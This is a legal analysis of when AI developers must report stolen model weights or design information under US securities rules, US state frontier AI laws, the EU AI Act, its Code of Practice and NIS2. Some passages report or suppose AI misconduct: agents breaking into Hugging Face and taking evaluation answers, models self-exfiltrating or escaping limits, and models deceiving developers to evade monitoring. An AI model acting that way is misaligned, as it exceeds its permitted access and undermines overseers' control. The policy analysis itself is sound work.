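A developer that announces a theft gives up some protection, and how much depends on what it discloses. Announcing that someone copied its weights reveals none of the numbers in the file. But if the developer says that an intruder read a discussion of a new way to clean training data, competitors learn that the method exists and is worth stealing, and the thief learns which of the stolen pages matter.

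An announcement can also expose weak security. If the developer admits that hundreds of people could download its weights, a defendant in a later trade-secret case can use the admission to argue that the developer did not take reasonable measures to protect them. Customers may sue, and other intruders may try the same route before the developer closes it. But publicity has a legal advantage, because anyone who later obtains the stolen weights will find it harder to claim ignorance of their origin. In both the US and the EU, a person who acquires a secret from the thief can be liable if they knew, or should have known, where it came from.

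xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has argued in court that compulsory disclosure can itself destroy a trade secret. Its case concerns a California law, Assembly Bill 2013, which has applied since January 2026. The law makes developers of generative AI publish a summary of their training data on their websites, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, and how the developer cleaned or modified them. xAI sued the state in December 2025. It claimed that competitors could learn its methods from such a summary, and that the state would therefore be taking its property without compensation. It also argued that the law was too vague and compelled it to speak.

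The property argument has a basis in precedent. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property under the Constitution, and that an owner who discloses it to people with no duty of confidence loses the property right. But the Court held that disclosure could amount to a taking only for data that Monsanto had given the government under a statutory promise of confidentiality, not for data that it had submitted knowing the government might release it.

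In March 2026, a federal district judge refused to suspend the California law while xAI's case continued. He accepted that datasets and details about them could in principle be trade secrets. But xAI had not shown that its own datasets, or the way it cleaned them, differed from those of its competitors. The ruling did not finally decide whether the law is constitutional.

Even if xAI eventually wins, its argument would have limited force against a duty to report intrusions. Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers to publish information that is close to the secret itself. A report to an authority can remain confidential and can describe a theft without reproducing what the thief took. Under the Economic Espionage Act, an owner already does not lose its rights in a secret by giving prosecutors information about it for a criminal case. The argument is strongest against a law that would make a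 developer publicly describe stolen design information in detail.

### Item 1.05 of Form 8-K

Companies listed on a US stock exchange must tell investors about important events between their regular reports, and most do so on Form 8-K. In 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, added Item 1.05 to the form, requiring companies to disclose cybersecurity incidents they determine to be material.

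The definition of an incident is broad enough to include model theft. It covers an unauthorised occurrence on or through a company's information systems that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or any information on them. The information need not be personal, so weights and research notes count just as customer records do. The definition applies even if nobody has used the information yet.

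Materiality is the harder condition. Under Supreme Court decisions, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important, or would see it as significantly changing the total mix of available information. For an uncertain event, materiality depends on both how likely the event is and how large its effect would be. When the SEC adopted Item 1.05, it told companies to consider harm to their reputation, customer relationships and competitiveness as well as the immediate financial cost, so a theft can be material before the company has lost any revenue.

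The company must decide whether an incident is material without unreasonable delay after discovering it. If it decides that the incident is material, it has four business days from then to file the form. A company that makes this decision on Friday 4 December 2026 has until Thursday 10 December. Because the deadline runs from the decision, not from the theft or its discovery, a long investigation can postpone the filing, provided the company is not stalling.

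The filing must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or reasonably likely effect on the company. It need not include technical details about the company's defences or planned response if disclosing them would hinder its recovery. If an incident is material because of the loss of the weights, the company can hardly describe the incident's nature and scope without mentioning them, although a notice to customers under California's breach law can leave them out.

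The US Attorney General can delay the disclosure by notifying the SEC in writing that it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The initial delay is up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances involving national security, a further 60 days are possible:

30 + 30 + 60 = 120 days.

Beyond that, the company needs an exemption from the SEC. Companies apply for a delay through the FBI, so a developer must tell the FBI about a material theft to postpone disclosing it to investors.

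F5, a US company whose products manage and protect network traffic, has used this procedure. State-backed hackers had entered its systems and taken some of its source code and information about undisclosed flaws. F5 discovered the intrusion in August 2025, the Justice Department approved a delay in September, and F5 announced the intrusion on 15 October, 67 days after discovering it. The case suggests how the rule could work for stolen weights or design information at a listed company, since the hackers took technical information and announcing the theft too early might have helped attackers.

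### The rule in 2026

Banking groups have petitioned the SEC to rescind Item 1.05. The SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* lists comments on the petition from May 2025 onwards. In January 2026, SEC chair Paul Atkins invited the public to suggest changes to Regulation S-K, the SEC's main set of rules on non-financial disclosure. He wrote in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (Atkins, 2026) that the goal was to focus on material information and avoid compelling companies to disclose the rest.

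Five financial trade associations replied in April. The legal site freewritings.law reports that they asked the SEC to rescind Item 1.05 and the related annual cybersecurity disclosures, or to narrow both considerably. They also wanted explicit protection from liability for forward-looking statements about cybersecurity.

The SEC does not appear to have changed Item 1.05, or formally proposed to change it, by late November 2026. A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026), a law firm's review dated 23 November, describes what looks like a line-by-line review of Regulation S-K and forecasts final rules on some other proposals in early 2027. The SEC (2026) has published a disclosure proposal on executive and director pay. Item 1.05 already applies only to material incidents, so it fits the chair's stated goal better than many other rules, but the pressure to repeal it continues.

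### Who is outside the rule

Item 1.05 does not apply to most privately held companies, however large, and OpenAI is the most important example among AI developers. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI may list its shares as early as 2027. Until it becomes subject to the SEC's reporting rules, it does not have to file a Form 8-K if someone steals its weights. The general ban on securities fraud also covers private share sales, so OpenAI could not legally lie to investors in a funding round about a material theft, but the ban does not require it to announce every theft.

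Many foreign companies listed in the US use Form 6-K instead of Form 8-K. SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S K* (2026), from the five associations, describes the disclosures required on Form 6-K as similar. What a company must report on Form 6-K depends largely on what it discloses, or has to disclose, in its home country or to its shareholders. In the EU, the Market Abuse Regulation requires listed companies to publish inside information that directly concerns them as soon as possible, though they may delay under certain conditions. News of a theft could qualify as inside information if it would significantly move the share price. Like Item 1.05, the regulation has no special rule for AI models.

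Anthropic became subject to the US rule in November 2026. In October it had published its Form S-1, the registration statement a company files before selling shares to the public. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned in the filing that hackers could gain access to proprietary data, including information about its models and other intellectual property. The possible attackers it named included states, insiders, and people who get a job at the company under a false identity.

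This warning described what could happen and neither reported a theft nor ruled one out. But a company takes a legal risk if it describes something as only a possibility when it has already happened. In 2021, a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, over claims that it had left its risk warnings unchanged after discovering a security flaw in its Google+ social network. So even a company that has not yet listed may have to disclose a material theft in its S-1, because investors would otherwise be misled.

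Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) calls Anthropic the first publicly traded frontier AI company. Alphabet and Meta also develop advanced models and have been listed for years, so the description is true only of companies that do little else. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic must now disclose a theft within four business days of deciding that it is material, but the listing does not oblige it to disclose a theft that it reasonably considers immaterial.

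### A loss too small for investors

A hypothetical theft at Anthropic shows how large that exception can be. Suppose an intruder copies the weights of an unreleased model that is unusually good at finding flaws in power-grid software. Anthropic expects the theft to cost it $500 million, including $300 million in lost revenue over the next year and $200 million for an investigation and better security.

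The company's real figures make this look small. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.96 billion. At that rate, a year's revenue would be:

$16.96 billion × 4 = $67.84 billion.

The loss is then:

- $0.5 billion ÷ $67.84 billion, or about 0.7 per cent of a year's revenue
- $0.5 billion ÷ $131.8 billion, or about 0.4 per cent of its cash and short-term investments at the end of September
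- $0.5 billion ÷ $1,300 billion, or about 0.04 per cent of its market value at the close of its first day of trading, as The Paypers reports it

Accountants often use 5 per cent as a first test of whether an error in a company's accounts is material. Applied loosely to revenue, that test gives a threshold of about $3.4 billion, nearly seven times the loss. Anthropic could therefore seriously argue that the theft was immaterial and that it did not have to announce it to investors. Meanwhile, a hostile government could be using the model to prepare attacks on electricity supplies. Those attacks would harm power companies and their customers, but would matter to Anthropic's investors only if they led to lawsuits against the company, new regulation or lost business.

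The argument has weaknesses. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. If it spread the $500 million evenly over four quarters, the $125 million in each would equal about 22 per cent of that loss, so how large the sum looks depends heavily on the figure it is compared with. The SEC's staff has also warned companies against relying only on a percentage to judge materiality. An investor might reasonably think that a developer unable to protect a dangerous model would soon face much stricter regulation. If the thief had taken the weights of Anthropic's best commercial model, it would be very hard to call the theft immaterial, since the company's business is selling access to such models.

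The same $500 million loss would almost certainly be material at a developer with annual revenue of $2 billion, where it would be 25 per cent of revenue. At Alphabet, it would be a smaller share of revenue than at Anthropic, and most of Alphabet's business does not depend on any one model. The threat to the power grid would be the same in all three cases.

Companies often prefer to keep attacks quiet, but they can disclose more than they have to. In January 2024, Microsoft used Item 1.05 to report that Russian state hackers had read the e-mail of senior executives, and in March it added that they had reached some of its source code. Microsoft had not concluded that the intrusion was likely to have a material financial effect. The SEC's staff later asked companies to report such incidents under a different item, so that investors could tell them apart from material ones.

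### Notice required by contract

A developer may also owe notice under private contracts. Business customers often require prompt notice of security incidents, but usually only those that affect their own data or the service they buy. The theft of an unreleased model's weights may affect neither. A customer could negotiate a broader clause, for example if it had paid for a custom version of the model and did not want its competitors to have it.

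Cloud providers often require customers to report unauthorised use of their accounts. A developer whose weights were stolen through a hijacked cloud account might have to tell the provider about the hijacking, though not necessarily what was in the files. If the intruder broke into the provider's own systems, the developer would depend on the provider for notice. This dependence is serious when another company stores the weights or runs the model for its customers.

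Insurers have more leverage over the developer, because cyber-insurance policies commonly require notice within a fixed time or as soon as practicable, and a company that waits too long may lose its cover. Many policies exclude the value of stolen intellectual property and pay only for things such as investigations, legal advice and lost business. A developer with such a policy may still need to report the theft of weights so that the insurer will pay for the investigation. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, Anthropic told investors that its contractual protections and insurance might be insufficient.

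The parties to these contracts normally keep such notices confidential, and they can agree to waive the notice requirement. If a developer breaks a notice clause, the other party may claim damages, end the contract or refuse to pay an insurance claim. Regulators learn of the theft only if someone passes the information on.

### The four cases

In case 1, the theft of an unreleased model's weights, the developer can sue the thief if it can identify him, and can ask prosecutors to act. A private developer such as OpenAI does not have to tell investors immediately. A listed developer must file a Form 8-K if the theft is material. The theft is likely to be material if the model was going to be the company's next main product, and less likely to be if the model was one of many or the company has other large businesses.

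Case 2, the theft of design information from an internal forum, would be harder to assess. The developer would have to identify which ideas in the forum were secret and valuable in order to sue, and estimate what a rival could do with them in order to judge materiality. A listed company could easily spend weeks on that estimate and conclude that the loss was immaterial. Item 1.05 did not yet exist at the time of the intrusion, and it would not have applied to OpenAI, which was a private company in 2023.

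The customer records in case 3 make a public filing more likely, because a large breach can drive customers away and lead to lawsuits. A listed developer has to judge the incident as a whole. If it files a Form 8-K about the customer records and leaves out a material theft of weights, the filing will be incomplete and probably misleading. If only the records are material, the developer may be able to omit the theft of the weights.

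Case 4 depends most heavily on contracts. A developer that shares its training methods with a contractor needs a confidentiality agreement, partly because it may otherwise fail the reasonable-measures test and lose its trade-secret rights in those methods. The agreement should also require the contractor to report any intrusion promptly, since trade-secret law does not require this.

Item 1.05 covers systems that a company uses as well as those it owns, and the SEC refused in 2023 to exempt incidents at suppliers. A listed developer may therefore have to disclose a material theft from a contractor, although it could argue that sending information to a contractor does not count as "using" the contractor's internal systems. Mercor is private, so it had no duty of its own under Item 1.05. Meta, one of Mercor's listed customers, would have to file only if the loss was material to a company of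 its size.

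## Incident reporting under the frontier AI laws of US states and the European Union

Breach-notification, trade-secret and securities laws apply to companies of every kind. Since 2024, the European Union and three US states have passed laws specifically for developers of the most capable AI models, often called frontier models. These laws require developers to report certain incidents, and the three state laws expressly mention stolen weights. Congress has passed no equivalent, and CNA noted in September 2026 that no single federal law is aimed at these companies.

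### The three state laws

California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, so California's reporting duty is the only one of the three in force in early December 2026. The Illinois law's rules on safety frameworks and audits start later, on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

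All three laws apply to "frontier developers". A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. For a chip that performs 10^15 operations per second, that would take:

10^26 ÷ 10^15 = 10^11 seconds, or more than 3,000 years.

A cluster of 100,000 such chips running at full speed would take about eleven and a half days to reach the threshold. Only a company with access to a very large data centre can reach it.

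Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but only large developers can be fined under these laws. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A start-up that trained a large enough model would therefore have to report an incident but could not be fined under these laws for failing to do so.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
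|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovering the incident | 72 hours from determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | 72 hours from having reason to believe that an incident has occurred |
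| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In all three states, the report is short and gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a brief description in plain words. The forms must also cover whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. The public can't obtain these reports under the states' public-records laws, but the agencies may pass them to other parts of government. California and Illinois require officials to "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before they do so, whereas New York leaves this to the office's discretion. Each state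 will also publish an annual summary that does not identify the companies.

None of the three laws limits liability. The Attorney General enforces the law in each state and could use a developer's report as evidence against the developer. The fines are small for the largest companies, though. Anthropic's reported revenue for the third quarter of 2026 averaged more than $1 million every eight minutes.

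### The clause on stolen weights

The three laws define a critical safety incident using the same four categories. In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, the first category covers "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights, but only if this "results in death or bodily injury". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contain the same clause.

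An intruder who copies the weights and stores them has therefore not caused a critical safety incident under this clause, however dangerous the model is. Suppose an intruder steals a model in March, and in September someone uses it in an attack that injures a hospital patient. The developer has no duty to report under this clause until the injury occurs, and then only if it learns of the injury and connects it with the theft. New York and Illinois require a report as soon as the developer has reason to believe that an incident has occurred. The developer need not be certain, but it must have reason to believe that someone was hurt.

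The 24-hour rule doesn't close this gap. It applies when a developer discovers that a *critical safety incident* poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Read literally, it would not require a report even if the developer learned in August that the thief was preparing the attack, because there would still be no critical safety incident. SB 53 directs courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes, so a judge might apply the rule to such a clear threat. A developer's lawyers could not count on that, and they could argue that the legislature chose its words deliberately.

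A second category, harm from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", covers some losses in which nobody is hurt. A catastrophic risk can involve more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The laws count intangible property, and the weights of a leading model might well be worth that much. But the harm must come from a frontier model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
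- carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

When human hackers copy a model's weights, the stolen model does none of these. The category might apply if an AI agent broke in and copied the weights by itself. Even then, the developer would still have its own copy and could deny having lost $1 billion of property. A fall in the value of its shares would not count as a loss of property.

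The third category is loss of control of a model resulting in death or bodily injury. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This fourth category does not require actual harm, but it covers the model's behaviour rather than an intruder's.

The whistleblower provisions of California's SB 53 define a critical safety incident more broadly, to include access to or theft of weights that results in damage to or loss of property. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects, namely those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of such incidents, but it does not expand what developers must report. To be protected, an employee who told the Attorney General about a concealed theft would need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a specific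 and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company had broken the law, but a company does not break the law by failing to report a theft that has injured nobody.

Large developers must also publish a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer. The states can fine a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework. A promise in the framework to report every theft of weights would therefore be enforceable, but developers don't have to make one. Developers also must not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, so a developer whose weights had been stolen would take a legal risk if it announced that they were secure.

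### New York's earlier wording

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025, included the "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of a frontier model's weights in its list of safety incidents. A developer had to report such an event within 72 hours if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if no one had been injured. Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. A model had to have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through a weapon of mass destruction or through serious crimes it committed with no meaningful human intervention.

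Under this wording, the theft of a model with advanced knowledge of biological weapons would probably have been reportable at once, because the theft gives a criminal that knowledge, while the theft of an ordinary chatbot's weights might not have been reportable. Cases between these two would have led to disputes over what counts as demonstrable evidence, but the disputes would have been about what the thief could do with the model, not whether anyone had been hurt yet. The maximum fines were also ten times as high, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

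In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul sent back the RAISE Act with its text crossed out and replaced by wording almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She signed the original bill on 19 December after legislators agreed to amend it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the amending bill was introduced on 6 January 2026. The amendment repealed the old article and replaced it with one that contains the injury condition.

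Hochul's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), called the changes "certain clarifications". City & State (2025) attributed the rewriting mainly to an effort to align the law with California's. Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline, but the legislators won a stricter one. The weights clause thus seems to have changed because New York adopted California's entire definition. *SB 53 APCP analysis* (2025), a paper on California's bill for a state Assembly committee, lists that definition with the injury condition already included.

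Because the three states use the same wording, developers do not have to apply three different tests to one event, but all three states have the same gap. New York may be able to close it without new legislation, because the amended act allows the office that administers it to consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. A rule on stolen weights would fit that purpose, although a developer might challenge it as a way around the definition the legislature chose.

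The change in wording would be small. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, has almost the same clause on unauthorised access to weights, their modification and their exfiltration in its draft dated 22 July, but omits the words about death or injury.

### The dispute over requiring harm

The strongest criticism of the state laws came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and took the answers to an internal evaluation, not model weights. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) used the breach to ask whether the state laws would require a report of a serious event that had injured nobody.

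They concluded that the state laws arguably would not have required OpenAI to report the incident. Three of the four categories of reportable incident require actual harm of a kind that had not occurred. The fourth covers deception, but it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or simply used every available means to complete their task. The evaluation was designed to measure hacking skill, so it probably did not count as one designed to bring out deception. The hardest question was whether an incident with limited financial harm showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI published an account on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, but the state laws may not have required it to.

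Arnold and Llerena mainly object that a harm threshold defeats the purpose of reporting. Governments know much less than developers about what models can do and how they fail, and reports are supposed to narrow that gap while there is still time to act. If a law covers only events with deaths or enormous damage, the government will usually have heard of them already. The conditions also require a developer to know things that only an investigation could establish, such as whether an incident shows a higher risk to the public. Arnold and Llerena would make model theft and loss of control reportable even without harm. They think the reports are brief enough that states could require them for a much wider range of events and keep the narrow categories for more demanding disclosures.

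The argument about timing is stronger for stolen weights than for the Hugging Face breach. Hugging Face was a victim with its own reasons to investigate, and it announced the intrusion before OpenAI explained it. When someone copies a developer's weights, there may be no other victim until the thief uses the model, so outsiders are unlikely to learn of the theft unless the developer discloses it.

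There are also reasons to keep the trigger narrow, including the burden on developers. In SB 53, the California legislature said it wanted to alert policymakers to serious risks without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Another concern is that agencies will receive too many reports to notice the important ones. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the FRONTIER Act, points out that three of that bill's four triggers require no harm. Its author, who is not a lawyer, reads the loss-of-control trigger as covering every model that breaks out of its test environment, and considers it essentially impossible to make a networked environment fully secure.

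The same problem could arise with weights. Suppose a developer's systems record 40 cases a month in which someone opens a file of weights without permission, nearly always an employee whose access rights are out of date. A duty to report every unauthorised access would produce 480 reports a year from that company alone. If the duty covered only cases where the weights had probably left the developer's control, the company might file no reports for years.

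Reports can also contain dangerous detail. SB 53 exempts them from public access because the legislature found that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Confidentiality reduces the risk, but a state agency that kept accounts of how intruders had reached several companies' weights would itself be an attractive target for hackers. This risk would grow if agencies got the investigative powers recommended by Arnold and Llerena, who accept that developers need clear rules on confidentiality. Where rapid reporting would interfere with the response, they suggest a simple notice at first and a full report once the developer has dealt with the incident.

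These objections justify limits on which events count and on what a report must contain, but they don't justify waiting for an injury before requiring a report. A legislature could leave out minor breaches of access rules and still require a three-line report when someone has probably copied the weights. RAND had counted one or two irreversible leaks of leading models by 2024, so such thefts should be rare and the reports would add little work for agencies. A rule that covered every loss of design information would be much harder to limit this way, because so much of that information circulates informally.

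### California's November 2026 recommendations

The incidents of summer 2026 led California to reconsider its law. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including ways to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and outside experts. The report came out on 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, and Newsom presented the recommendations two days later, according to Random Length News.

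The recommendations would expand what developers must report to government agencies and shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. They would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, who may be the only outsiders to know of a theft.

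The shorter deadline would make no difference to a theft that injures nobody, because such a theft does not trigger the deadline under the present definition. Wider reporting might or might not include such thefts. Newsom's order responded to AI agents that had escaped their limits, and a legislature could require reports of every such escape without changing the clause on stolen weights. The recommendations have no legal force, and any bill to adopt them will probably reach Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December 2026.

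### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's reporting duty applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Providers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. The Commission may therefore learn of a model before the public does.

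Under Article 55, these providers must record serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, and where appropriate to national authorities. The report must include possible corrective measures. The article also requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, so a provider can break the law by protecting the weights poorly, even if nobody has stolen them.

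Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition is broader than the American one because it includes harm to property and breaches of fundamental-rights law. But it still covers only listed results, and the theft of weights is not one of them. A regulator could argue that losing a valuable model is serious harm to the developer's property. It could also argue that, if the weights contained personal data and the developer had protected them badly, the theft involved a breach of data-protection law, since data protection is a fundamental right in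 the EU. A developer could reply that the definition concerns AI systems that malfunction or cause harm, not copied files. From the Act's wording alone, it is uncertain whether case 1 must be reported.

Article 78 requires the Commission and national authorities to keep the information they receive confidential and to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only information that is strictly necessary and must protect it with adequate cybersecurity. Arnold and Llerena point out that the article also lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements. A report filed in Brussels about a stolen American model could in principle reach US officials this way, but only if such an agreement existed.

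### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further than the Act. Independent experts drafted it with the participation of developers, researchers and other groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security applies to providers of models with systemic risk and sets these deadlines for a first report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

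- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the "(self-)exfiltration" of model weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations

The second deadline covers "(self-)exfiltration", so it applies both when an outsider copies the weights and when the model copies itself out of the developer's systems. It applies even if no one is injured. It is also shorter than the deadline for a death, perhaps because a quick response can still limit the damage from stolen weights.

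The first report covers the dates of the incident, the harm and those affected, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. While the incident is unresolved, the company must update the report at least every four weeks. It must submit a final report, including a root cause analysis, within 60 days after the incident is resolved. The AI Office therefore receives far more information than a US state agency, which would get a short statement.

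The Code's reporting deadlines do not mention design information, but the phrase "serious cybersecurity breach" is open-ended, because exfiltration of weights is only one example. If an intruder took the complete code and training methods for a model, the AI Office could reasonably regard that as a serious breach involving the model. That would be much harder to argue if the intruder had read scattered discussions on a staff forum. A cautious company might still report, but the Code gives no clear rule that the AI Office could enforce.

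The Code is voluntary. By August 2025, its signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it. The Commission and the member states have approved the Code as an adequate way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. A provider that doesn't sign must show this by other adequate means. Meta therefore has the same duty under Article 55 as the others, but it has not accepted the five-day deadline.

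A signatory that conceals a theft of weights breaks its commitment under the Code, but the Commission can fine it only for breaking the Act. If the theft caused none of the results listed in Article 3(49), the company could argue that the Code goes beyond what the law requires. That argument would carry some risk, because the company would have given up the easiest way to prove its compliance and the Commission could also examine whether its cybersecurity was adequate.

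It is also somewhat unclear whether developers must report incidents involving models they have not released. The AI Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but the Code's reporting commitment covers the model's entire life. A signatory should therefore report the theft of weights from a model it is preparing to release. A company that has not signed the Code would have a fairly strong argument that the Act did not yet apply to such a model, especially if the company had never intended to sell the model in Europe.

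### The Commission's enforcement powers

The Article 55 duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until a year later. Providers of models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For newer models, the Commission can now:

- demand documents and information, under Article 91
- evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the model and if necessary its source code, under Article 92
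- require a provider to comply or to reduce a serious systemic risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model, under Article 93

A request under Article 91 must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information the Commission wants and set a deadline for the reply. If a newspaper reported a rumour that someone had stolen a developer's weights, the Commission could ask the developer about it. The state laws give their agencies no comparable power to demand answers about an incident the developer has not reported.

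The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules or for giving a false answer to a formal request. For a company with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue over a full year, the maximum would be:

3 per cent × $67.84 billion = about $2 billion.

That is roughly 2,000 times California's maximum fine for one violation. A company would usually pay far less than the European maximum, but it can't treat a European fine as a minor expense.

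### NIS2

The other European law is the NIS2 Directive, the EU's general law on the cybersecurity of important services. It covers medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, such as energy, transport, banking, healthcare and digital infrastructure. AI development is not a listed sector, so the directive covers an AI developer only if it also provides a listed service.

For most large developers, the relevant service is cloud computing. NIS2 defines it as a digital service that gives customers remote, on-demand access to a flexible pool of shared computing resources, and the directive's introduction says this can include software delivered as a service. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are clearly covered because they run cloud businesses. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which lets customers run its models over the internet, arguably provides a cloud service too, though it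 could reply that its customers buy a model's answers, not computing resources. National authorities are the first to decide whether such a developer is covered, and many member states were late to put the directive into national law.

A covered company must report every significant incident to the national authority or cyber-response team in three steps:

- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident
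- a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware of it
- a final report within one month of the 72-hour notification

A Commission regulation from October 2024 specifies when an incident is "significant" under NIS2 for cloud providers and some other digital companies. An incident qualifies if it has caused, or could cause, a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5 per cent of annual turnover, whichever is lower. It also qualifies if it has led, or could lead, to the exfiltration of the company's trade secrets. Because of this second test, NIS2 is the only law considered here that can clearly require a company to report stolen design information even if nobody is injured, no customer data is lost and investors are unaffected.

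The rule uses the EU's definition of a trade secret, so the developer must have taken reasonable steps to keep the information secret. A developer that reports the theft of its training methods is therefore claiming that it protected them, and the authority can check whether it did. The developer might also argue that it need not report an intrusion confined to a research system, because NIS2 concerns incidents affecting the services it provides. That argument is hard to reconcile with the trade-secrets test, because the theft of a secret often does not disrupt the company's services.

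Under NIS2, the maximum fine for the most important organisations must be at least €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the directive, notifying an incident must not in itself increase a company's liability, but the authority can still penalise poor security that the notification reveals.

### The four cases

The results for the four test cases depend on whether the developer has signed the Code and whether it provides a service that NIS2 covers.

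| Case | State laws | AI Act and Code | NIS2, if it covers the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Weights of an unreleased model | No report unless someone is injured | Report within 5 days under the Code; uncertain under the Act alone | Report within 24 hours |
| 2. Design information from an internal forum | No report | Probably no report | Report within 24 hours, if the information includes trade secrets |
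| 3. Weights and customer account records | No report about either unless someone is injured | Report about the weights within 5 days under the Code | Report within 24 hours |
| 4. Training methods held by a contractor | No report | Probably no report | Uncertain, because the intruder entered the contractor's systems |

Suppose that the developer in case 1 is a signatory, provides a cloud service in the EU and discovers the theft on the morning of Monday 1 March 2027. NIS2 requires it to submit an early warning by Tuesday morning and a fuller notification by Thursday morning. Its first report to the AI Office is due by Saturday 6 March. It would not have to report the theft to authorities in California, New York or Illinois, even if it had trained the model in California and the thief had copied it from a data centre there.

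NIS2 applies most clearly to case 2, because the forum would probably contain some trade secrets. The developer would have to report the intrusion before it had finished reading the stolen discussions, because NIS2 covers incidents that *could* lead to the loss of secrets. OpenAI did not face this duty over the 2023 intrusion, since member states did not have to apply NIS2 until October 2024.

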